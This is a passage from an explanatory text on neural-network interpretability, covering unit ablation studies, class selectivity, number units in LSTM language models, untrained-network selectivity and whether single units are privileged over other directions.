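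Morcos and colleagues also removed many units, one after another in random order, to see how much networks rely on individual units in general. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels, and they were more sensitive to random noise added to all units at once. Similarly, among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new photographs withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a unit removed at random is more likely to be one the network relies on.

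Batch normalization, which lowers the class selectivity of units, also made networks more robust to these removals. Morcos and colleagues suggested from this that highly selective units may harm performance. The inference is weak because batch normalization also changes many other things about training, which could explain the robustness instead. Testing it requires changing selectivity alone, which researchers later did by adding a selectivity term to the training objective.

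Morcos and Barrett (2018) summed up the result in a post for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, by saying that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing neurons with no obvious preference. The research paper is more careful, noting that the experiments measured selectivity only for classes, so the result may not hold for units that respond to other features, such as wheels.

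A unit can detect one clear feature and still get only a middling score on the class selectivity index. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network detects fur, with an average activation of 10 for cats, dogs, deer and horses and 0 for the other six classes. The mean over the nine classes other than cats is 30/9 ≈ 3.3, so the index is (10 − 3.3) / (10 + 3.3) = 0.5, even though removing the unit could damage accuracy on four classes. Units in early layers respond mostly to edges, textures and curves, which occur in nearly every class. An early unit that clearly detects one of these features and is important to the network's accuracy would therefore usually have a low index. This could account for some of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it.

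In an experiment by Ukita, cited by Amjad and colleagues, removing early-layer units that were selective for edge orientation harmed classification more than removing unselective ones.

### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of removing a selective unit. Their main example is unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The photographs that activate it most show beds. Removing it lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

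Every class has the same number of test photographs, so overall accuracy is the average over the 365 classes. The loss on youth hostels therefore lowers it by only

23 / 365 ≈ 0.06 points,

and the loss on bedrooms by another 0.04. Together they make up about half of the overall drop, allowing for rounding. Each class had 200 photographs, so the unit's removal cost the network 46 youth hostels out of 73,000 photographs of all kinds.

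Removing any single unit from that layer lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over ten points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

 

Zhou and colleagues measured each unit's importance by the drop in accuracy for the class that suffered most when the unit was removed. But the worst of 365 results will look bad even if the unit has no special role in any class. Suppose removing a unit only changes a few borderline answers, so that on average four of the 200 photographs in each class become wrong and four others become right. The net change in a class then has a standard deviation of √8 ≈ 2.8 photographs. The worst of 365 classes will typically be about three standard deviations down, which is eight or nine photographs, or roughly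 four percentage points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the researchers had only 50 test photographs for each. If answers changed at the same rate, the worst class there would typically lose about ten points.

Chance of this kind can't explain a drop of 23 points, let alone 50. Zhou and colleagues also applied the same measure to random combinations of units, which are equally subject to this chance effect, and the worst-case drops were smaller than for single units. Their best evidence is that the damage was partly predictable. They trained a classifier on units from three copies of the network to predict, from measures such as class selectivity, which class would have the largest drop when a unit was removed. On units from two other copies, it was right about 39% of the time, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random.

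It is less clear how well selectivity predicts the size of the damage. Zhou and colleagues describe the relationship between class selectivity and the worst-class drop as particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, who include two of the original study's researchers, put the correlation at about −0.22 and call it relatively weak. The correlation is negative because drops are recorded as negative numbers, so more selective units do tend to cause larger drops. But it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant for every class.

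The two groups' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Selective units matter little to average accuracy across all classes, but some matter a lot to a few classes. These class-specific effects are relevant to explaining why a network recognises bedrooms, for example. Whether a particular selective unit is important still has to be tested by removing it.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

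One unit rarely accounts for all of a network's ability to recognise a class. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

Bau and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. They ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt a class on the training photographs, then measured the damage on held-out photographs. This prevents a unit from looking important because of a few unlucky test images. They measured how well the network distinguished each class from all the others using balanced accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing.

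The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. The researchers also removed the 20 most important units and, in a separate test, all the other units.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | Choosing among all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
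| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Without the top four units it would recognise 28%, and without the top 20 only 7%. The results for other classes were similar. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced balanced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

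This looks like the sparse code from the eight-object example, with a small group of units for each class and a lot of sharing between groups. The top-20 lists have 365 × 20 = 7,300 places and there are only 512 units, so the average unit appears in about 14 lists. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to the most classes matched nameable concepts better than units important to one class or none. A snow unit, for example, is easy to name and useful for many kinds of scene, so the class selectivity index is again a poor guide to which units have a clear meaning.

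Experiments with altered images support the ablation results. Bau and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The change lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, people's heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered photographs, the units that changed most were the ones that ablation had identified as important to the original class and the false one.

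They also removed units from a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them. Forcing 20 door units on could add a door to a building, but hardly ever to a tree or the sky. The units clearly affect what the network draws, but nearly half of the tree area remained without the tree units, so other units in the layer must also help to produce trees.

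### When other units can take over

Suppose three units all switch on for waterfalls, and a later unit outputs "waterfall" if at least one of them is on. Removing all three destroys the network's ability to recognise waterfalls, but removing any one changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that none of them matters.

Cumulative ablation, which removes more and more units while tracking accuracy, can reveal such spare capacity. Amjad and colleagues used it on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 500 units in the fourth hidden layer. About 100 of the most informative units in that layer were enough for full performance, but the researchers had to remove about 250 before the network could no longer classify. In the third layer, only about 70 units were active. Removing those 70 disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

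In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found redundancy even in a tiny handwritten-digit network with 20 units in its first hidden layer. With units 4 and 16 both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it classified correctly with only one of them removed. Single units also mattered far more in this network than in AlexNet. Removing one of them lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing any one of four others made almost no difference. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7, presumably because that unit had helped the network recognize other digits but made it worse at recognizing fives.

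Units that seem useless when measured one at a time can also be necessary. Amjad and colleagues point out that in an exclusive-or task, two units can each carry no information about the answer while the pair determines it completely. Removing either one would reduce the network to chance accuracy.

Amjad and colleagues also offered an explanation for why selective units had seemed so unimportant. Selectivity tends to rise from early layers to late ones, while the damage from removing a unit tends to fall. Ranking the units of a whole network together therefore mixes up a unit's selectivity with its position. In an invented network with three units in each of two layers, the effect looks like this:

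| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Points lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing the more selective unit always does more damage, so the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Across all six units it is −0.54, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. When Amjad and colleagues ranked units within each layer separately, removing the more selective or more informative ones usually did more harm than removing random ones. But in the second layer of networks trained on pictures of clothes, removing the least selective units was also worse than removing random ones.

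The paradox probably explains only part of the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer, and it was still negative in the early layers. The two studies used different kinds of network. Morcos's convolutional networks had batch normalization, which weakened the relationship in Amjad's experiments too.

A damaged network can also learn to do without the missing units. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the units from one layer of VGG-19, a large image network, and retrained it for one pass through the training images. Its top-five accuracy, which is how often the right class was among its top five guesses, was then within one percentage point of the original. After repeated rounds of removal and retraining had eliminated about 80% of the layer, accuracy was still within four points of the original. An ablation without retraining therefore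 shows which units a network currently relies on, but retraining may let it perform nearly as well without many of them.

In larger models, other units can compensate for a removed unit without retraining, as Gandelsman and colleagues found in CLIP. If removing one unit has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the unit was doing nothing.

### Units for singular and plural

A single unit can still be indispensable when no other unit duplicates its function. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found a clear case in a network trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word, with two layers of 650 LSTM units each.

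In the sentence "The boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. The researchers generated 600 sentences for each of many such patterns and counted how often the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then removed each unit, one at a time. When the nearer noun differed in number from the subject, only removing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around the 50% expected from guessing.

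| Sentence type | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | little change | 54.0% |
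| Sentences from ordinary text | 93.9% | 75.3% | little change |

"Little change" here means a loss of less than ten points. Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues called these units "grandmother" cells, citing Bowers. They replicated their main findings in networks with other random starting weights and settings, so the result isn't specific to one training run.

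Accuracy on the short sentences holds up because other units also carry number. The researchers identified ten that hold the number of the latest noun, and removing them reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. But such units switch to singular at "car" and lose the plural of "boys". Only the two long-range units keep the subject's number until the verb. A classifier could do without the sentiment unit, probably because many other units carried usable information about sentiment at the end of a review, whereas almost nothing else in this network preserved the subject's number past a misleading noun.

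Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the units carry the subject's number to the verb. As in the unit that tracks quotations, the gate f controls how much of its memory a unit keeps, and the gate i controls how much it adds. At the subject, the number unit stores whether the noun is singular or plural. Until the verb, f stays near 1 and i stays low, so the singular "car" can't overwrite the plural "boys". The unit's outgoing weights then favour one form of the verb over the other.

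A third unit, number 1150, controls the timing. It is active from the subject to the verb, even if another verb comes in between, and its activation drops right after the verb. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes it as one of several "syntax" units and reports that its activity followed the main subject and verb across various constructions. Its weights to the number units' f gates were 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their i gates were 16 and 7 below it. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore preserves what the number units have stored and keeps new nouns from changing it.

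This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy alone. The ablations show that the network depends on the two units, the recordings show that the units hold the right information at the right time, and the weights show how that information enters and leaves them. The test sentences also helped by isolating one ability. Removing the singular unit had little effect on sentences from ordinary text, so a researcher who used only those would have missed the unit's role.

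### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed what can go wrong when removal is the only evidence. Jonas and Kording simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, a 3,510-transistor chip that engineers fully understand. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start.

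When the transistors were disabled one at a time, 1,565 of them could be lost with no effect, while the loss of any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Losing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Each transistor on this chip helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. Some transistors were essential only to Donkey Kong because it needed their operation while starting up and the other two games didn't. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that these transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. If three hundred games had been tested, many of them would probably have been necessary for dozens of games.

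Recording from the transistors didn't help much either. Jonas and Kording plotted tuning curves and found transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they knew that none of these transistors was directly related to brightness. A transistor could therefore be selective for one thing and necessary for another, and both findings would be misleading about its function.

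Units in a trained network may be more specialised than a processor's transistors, but someone who knew only the effects of removing the bed unit could make the same mistake about it. Its removal hurt recognition of youth hostels more than any other class, so without the photographs of beds, "youth-hostel unit" would have seemed a reasonable name. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor could repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. The sentences about boys and cars came close to doing this for grammatical number.

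## Whether networks need selective units

Ablating a unit shows what a trained network loses without it, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit, because training adjusted the other weights with that unit present. In the eight-object example, a brain with the localist code needs its cup cell to represent the cup, but the three-cell code represents the cup without a dedicated cell. To find out whether selective units are necessary, researchers have to train networks to be less selective and compare the results.

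### Training against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos ran this experiment for *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. They added the class selectivity index to the loss that training minimises:

loss = −ln p − α · S,

where −ln p is the ordinary classification loss and S is the network's average index. They averaged within each layer before averaging across layers, so that later layers, which have more units, didn't dominate. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective.

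Training reduces selectivity if α is negative, because selectivity then adds to the loss, and increases it if α is positive. With α at −1, an average selectivity index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. Lowering the index to 0.22 reduces the total loss as long as −ln p rises by less than 0.13. Top-60 precision couldn't replace the index in the loss because it changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient.

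Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. Tiny ImageNet, one of their two datasets, contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and photographs | Reduction in average index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold, from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold, to 0.12 | no significant change |
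| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold, from 0.35 to 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity did harm even at the smallest weight tested, 0.1. At a weight of 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. In ResNet20 the reward also left many units permanently silent, but accuracy still fell with a type of unit that can't become permanently silent. When ResNet20 had already lost 5% of its accuracy, most of its units still responded to over 80% of the photographs, so they hadn't reached a high index simply by going silent on almost everything.

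The effect of reducing selectivity depended on the layer. In the first three layers, it improved ResNet18's accuracy and lowered ResNet20's only slightly or not at all. In the last three, it improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point and lowered ResNet20's.

All of this concerns selectivity for classes. Edge detectors each respond to one clear feature but usually have a low class selectivity index, so a network with a very low average index could still be full of units that do the same.

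In *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), a Facebook AI post, the same two researchers ask whether class selectivity is like a car's engine or like its exhaust, which varies with speed but doesn't propel the car. They argue that if networks can recognise cats without cat neurons, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. That conclusion goes too far, because an interpreter usually wants to explain a network already trained in the ordinary way, and that network may well use its cat neurons even if another network could manage without them.

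The less selective networks are more robust to blur and noise, but more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to cause errors.

### Whether the selectivity moved elsewhere

A network could reduce the penalty without losing selectivity by spreading it over several units. Suppose a network that separates cats from dogs has two units with an index of 1, one that is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and another that is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs. Training could replace them with unit P, which is 3 for cats and 2 for dogs, and unit Q, which is 2 for cats and 3 for dogs. Each now has an index of (3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.2. But the direction 3P − 2Q is 5 for cats and 0 for dogs, so it is as selective as the original cat unit.

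To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of one layer's units that match combinations of another's. It gives a distance of 0 if one layer merely remixes the other, as P and Q remix the original pair. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, except at the weakest penalty in ResNet18. The penalty therefore did more than remix the units. This difference doesn't show that the class-selective directions had disappeared, since something else in the layers could have changed.

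A more direct check was to search each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity index. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, which is good evidence that selectivity declined in combinations of units too. Because the search measured an average, it could still miss a few strong directions. In a layer of 512 units, ten perfectly selective directions would add only about 0.02 to the average. The search could also miss selective directions that weren't perpendicular to each other.

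In the last two convolutional layers, the maximum hardly changed. That makes sense because the output unit for cats computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so to classify well, the network needs a direction just before the output along which activations are usually higher for cats than for other things. The experiment shows that single units need little class selectivity, although combinations of units near the output still have it.

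An even simpler way to lower the index is to add a constant to all of a unit's activations. A unit that averages 10 for cats and 0 for everything else has an index of 1. Adding 90 to every activation raises the averages to 100 and 90 and lowers the index to 0.05, but the next layer can subtract the 90 without losing any information. Added constants can't fully explain the penalty's effect, because the penalty also lowered the units' precision, which depends only on how a unit ranks the photographs.

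### Class-selective units early in training

Networks learn a lot of class selectivity even though they may not need much of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation by tracking the class selectivity index during training. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured the index after every epoch, or pass through the training photographs. The index rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's modules, which are successive groups of layers. It fell within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

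The researchers then penalised selectivity in the first three modules with α set to −20. When they applied the penalty from the start, accuracy was much lower and had not recovered after 60 epochs. When they waited until the end of the first epoch or later, accuracy was close to normal.

Ablation gave weaker evidence that selective units matter early in training. Removing the most selective units did more damage early in training than later, and the difference was clear in two of the first three modules. But at every stage, removing random units from these modules did even more damage. The selective units were more important than random ones only in the last module.

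These results limit the earlier conclusion but do not overturn it. The gain on Tiny ImageNet came from a penalty of −1 throughout training, and Ranadive and colleagues also found little difference between penalised and ordinary networks at that strength. Networks seem to tolerate a moderate reduction in selectivity from the start of training, but a drastic reduction only if it begins after the first epoch.

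Selective units aren't strictly necessary even early in training, since a network that had the strong penalty for only its first four epochs caught up by epoch 20. The penalty may also have done harm for reasons unrelated to selective units. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. With an average selectivity index of 0.35, the penalty is 20 × 0.35 = 7, so at the start, eliminating selectivity would reduce the total loss about as much as classifying perfectly. Applying an equally large penalty to some other property during the first epoch would help show whether the harm came from reducing selectivity or from the size of the penalty.

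Ranadive and colleagues speculate that a barely trained network behaves almost linearly, so later layers can reuse crude class signals from early ones. The modules' activations were much more alike in the first few epochs, which fits this explanation. If this is right, the class-selective units in the early layers of a trained network are mostly left over from an early reliance on these crude signals, which the network no longer needs.

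### Selective units in untrained networks

Some selectivity is present before training. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted each position in a feature map as a separate unit, so the last convolutional layer had 43,264 units. On average, 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. Their threshold would select about 22 units by chance if no unit distinguished faces from the other pictures.

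The face-selective units also responded more strongly to faces than to other images in collections that the researchers hadn't used to find the units, and they responded less to scrambled faces. Images that the researchers synthesized to activate these units strongly looked roughly like faces. Other categories had selective units too. In one analysis there were 465 face units and 772 horn units, and 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had selective units of their own. Classes with simple, distinctive shapes tended to have more selective units.

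A classifier that used only the face units detected faces about as well as one that used the whole layer. Baek and colleagues conclude that the untrained network can detect faces, but they trained the classifier on labelled pictures, so only the network beneath it was untrained. A classifier that used units selective for the other objects also detected faces.

Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs made the face units less selective, while adding face pictures to the training set made them more selective. The network trained with the added faces had fewer face units than the untrained network, but a classifier using them detected faces better.

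Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that untrained networks also contain units selective for the number of items in a picture. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes how such units can arise from a weighted sum of units that rise with number and units that fall. An invented example shows how this works:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
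| Rising unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Falling unit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum minus 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The combined unit responds most strongly to four dots, although it was not trained to count. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also reports number units in an untrained network, a third of which responded most strongly to an empty picture. The responses of number units varied more in the untrained network than in a trained one.

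A unit's selectivity isn't evidence that the network learned it for its task. Comparing the network with an untrained one, as Le and colleagues did for their face unit, is more informative.

### Place-like units in image networks

Luo, Mok and Love (2024) applied the same kind of control to a well-known group of brain cells in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near a wall. Many neuroscientists think these cells underlie an animal's sense of where it is.

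Luo and colleagues simulated an animal wandering around a room and gave its views to networks built for recognising objects. Many units met criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, even in networks with random weights. A linear readout could recover the animal's location, direction and distance from the nearest wall. A new readout trained after removing the units that best fitted the criteria did about as well as one trained after removing random units.

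In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo and colleagues conclude that spatial cell types, such as place and head-direction cells, are inevitable in any sufficiently complex system and superfluous to spatial cognition. The reviews eLife published with the paper accept that the networks are a useful control but dispute this conclusion. One reviewer notes that place and head-direction cells keep working in the dark, when an image network would have no useful input. Another points out that most of the spatial units also depended on which way the animal was facing, so a "border" unit may just respond to a wall seen from one angle. That reviewer adds that reading out a position isn't navigation, and that a proper test would compare how the network navigates with and without these units.

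The reply is that the work was never meant to model the brain, only to offer a null hypothesis that claims about special cell types should have to beat. The result is valuable for that purpose. But calling such cells "superfluous" is a claim about what a system uses, whereas a new readout, like Thomas and French's analysis of tree-selective cells, shows only that the remaining units carry enough information.

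A reviewer also asked about grid cells, which fire at many locations arranged in a regular grid. Luo and colleagues didn't look for these. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), Dorrell and Whittington nevertheless interpret grid cells as an accurate code for path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), grid and place units both appear in a network that learns only to predict its next sensory observation. A unit can therefore be useful for navigation even if the network wasn't trained to navigate.

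### A hypothesis that could fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on appealing pictures and too little on predictions that could turn out wrong. They consider the claim that selective units are the foundation of how networks function. No experiment could refute this claim, because it doesn't specify what a foundation would do. The prediction that networks contain selective units is testable, but so weak that it holds even for an untrained AlexNet. A better prediction is that removing these units will reduce accuracy, because it concerns cause and effect.

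Their strongest version specifies a feature, the images on which accuracy should fall, and a rival explanation. For curve units, it predicts that removing one lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity for curves. Suppose three units have selectivities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The hypothesis passes this test if removing them one at a time lowers accuracy on clocks and bowls by 1, 2 and 3 points. It fails if each removal lowers accuracy by 2 points, or by no more than removing a random unit does. The rival explanation is that the network relies more on a combination of units. In that case, zeroing a curve direction spread across several units should lower accuracy more than removing any single one.

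They also ask for controls, citing saliency maps as a cautionary example. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's answer, but when Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' weights with random ones, many of the maps hardly changed.

The curve prediction may be too strict, since removing a very selective unit can leave accuracy unchanged if other units do the same job. The prediction also covers only what the trained network depends on. Someone who claims that a network has to learn curve units could instead predict that penalising selectivity for curves throughout training will lower accuracy more on round objects than on square ones.

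## Whether single units are more meaningful than other directions

Leavitt and Morcos's rival explanation for the curve units is that the network relies more on a combination of units, and this explanation applies to any selective unit. A layer with n units turns each input into n activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes gives another set of n directions that describe the same points equally well. If those directions respond to nameable things as clearly as the units do, interpreters have no particular reason to study units rather than other directions.

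### Rotating two units

Suppose unit F responds to fur and unit W to wheels. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with

u = (F + W) / √2 and v = (W − F) / √2.

| Photograph | F | W | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| car | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| cat in a car | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 0 |
| empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear readout can still recover F as (u − v) / √2 and W as (u + v) / √2, and the distances between the photographs stay the same. But u responds equally to cats and cars, and v has the same value for a cat in a car as for an empty road. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rotation can produce mixed units like these even though the features' directions remain perpendicular.

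Whether a network could use u and v as its units depends on what it does next. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a two-layer network with no nonlinear function between the layers. If A and B are its weight matrices and Q is a rotation with inverse Qᵀ, then

(B Qᵀ)(Q A) x = B A x,

so the rotated network gives the same output for every input x. Training such a network to give the right output provides no reason to prefer one set of axes.

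A nonlinear function applied to each unit separately changes this. Suppose the weighted sums for a photograph are 4 for F and −4 for W. The function max(0, z) turns them into 4 and 0, which preserves the evidence of fur. The rotated sums are 0 and −5.7, and the same function turns both into 0, so no later layer can recover the fur from them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the unit axes of such a layer a privileged basis. The nonlinearity encourages features to align with these axes, though they often don't.

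*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested whether the activation function makes activations cluster around the unit axes, using new functions that favour other directions. After training, the activations clustered only around the directions those functions favoured. Units therefore seem to be special because of the activation function applied to them.

A transformer's residual stream is a running sum, with one list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Each layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. The stream has no activation function acting on each number separately, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights that read and write it would leave the model's behaviour the same. Its normalisation steps complicate this a little, but nothing in the design gives a strong reason for one number in the list to mean more than a random combination of them.

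### Random directions in image networks

The first well-known test suggested that single units are no more meaningful than random directions, even in image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used images that the networks had not seen in training to compare those that most activate a unit with those that score highest along a random direction. In a network for handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for random directions in AlexNet also seemed related.

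"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) concluded that there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of such units, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. But its evidence was a comparison by eye, without scores, of the images that most activated each unit or combination.

Bau and colleagues tested the same claim in 2017 with their overlap score, which uses a direction's strongest responses across a whole labelled collection instead of a handful of top images. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of distinct concepts that the layer's axes matched fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. If units were no better than random directions, the number should have stayed about the same.

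The rotation didn't remove any information, since the next layer could undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* also tests whether a network can learn to use a rotated layer. The researchers froze the lower layers of a scene network with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the top three layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. They repeated the concept count ten times on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and rotation reduced the count in both.

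One of their examples helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. The top image patches for one rotated direction all seemed to show heads, as did those for the best head unit. But over the whole collection, the direction overlapped with heads less well than the unit did.

The rotation experiment is the better evidence, although it compares the units only with random mixtures of all 256, which are not hard to beat. Some other set of axes might match more concepts than the units. A fifth of the matches remained after rotation, so a random direction sometimes gets a label too. Anyone who reports labelled units should therefore say how many labels random directions get by the same method.

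### Axes shared by brains and networks

Another test does not require a list of concepts. If a network's axes were arbitrary, two networks trained separately would not be expected to share them. Researchers can give both networks the same inputs, match each unit in one to the most similar unit in the other, and measure the correlation between matched pairs on new inputs. They then rotate the axes of one network and repeat the test.

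Suppose a second network also has a fur unit and a wheel unit, and that fur and wheels vary equally and independently. The two fur units have a correlation of 1, as do the two wheel units. Rotating the first network's activations by 45 degrees lowers the best correlation between any of its units and the second network's fur unit to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Measures that compare only the distances between activations for different inputs would not change.

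Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for shared axes in data from several brain systems and in convolutional networks. They found axes that were consistent across individuals, across networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes need fewer active cells and less wiring to later stages than other axes, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

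Research on shared axes covers both single cells and voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. A voxel averages over a very large number of cells. Agreement between two people's voxels shows that patches of their cortex have similar preferences. This could happen if cells with similar tuning sit together, even if no cell in one brain has a close counterpart in the other. Voxel data are therefore weaker evidence about single cells than electrode recordings are.

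*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that networks contain units selective for classes such as faces, places and food, although they have no information about how much these classes matter to people. It presents this as an objection to the idea that brains have special axes for such classes because of their importance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) instead attributes privileged axes to the constraints of the task. It cites the striped patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex prefer, which also appear in the early layers of networks trained only on a final task. The argument is that a hard task has few good solutions, so different systems tend to arrive at similar ones.

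### Patterns that change with the sentences

The argument from nonlinear functions predicts that single units have no advantage in the residual stream, which can be tested in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early transformer whose final layer represents a sentence with 768 numbers. They took sentences from four collections and showed them to annotators in sets of ten. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

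| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for one unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

With so few sets, a difference of up to about 20 percentage points between units and random directions could have gone unnoticed. Still, a pattern in a unit's top sentences is poor evidence that the unit is special.

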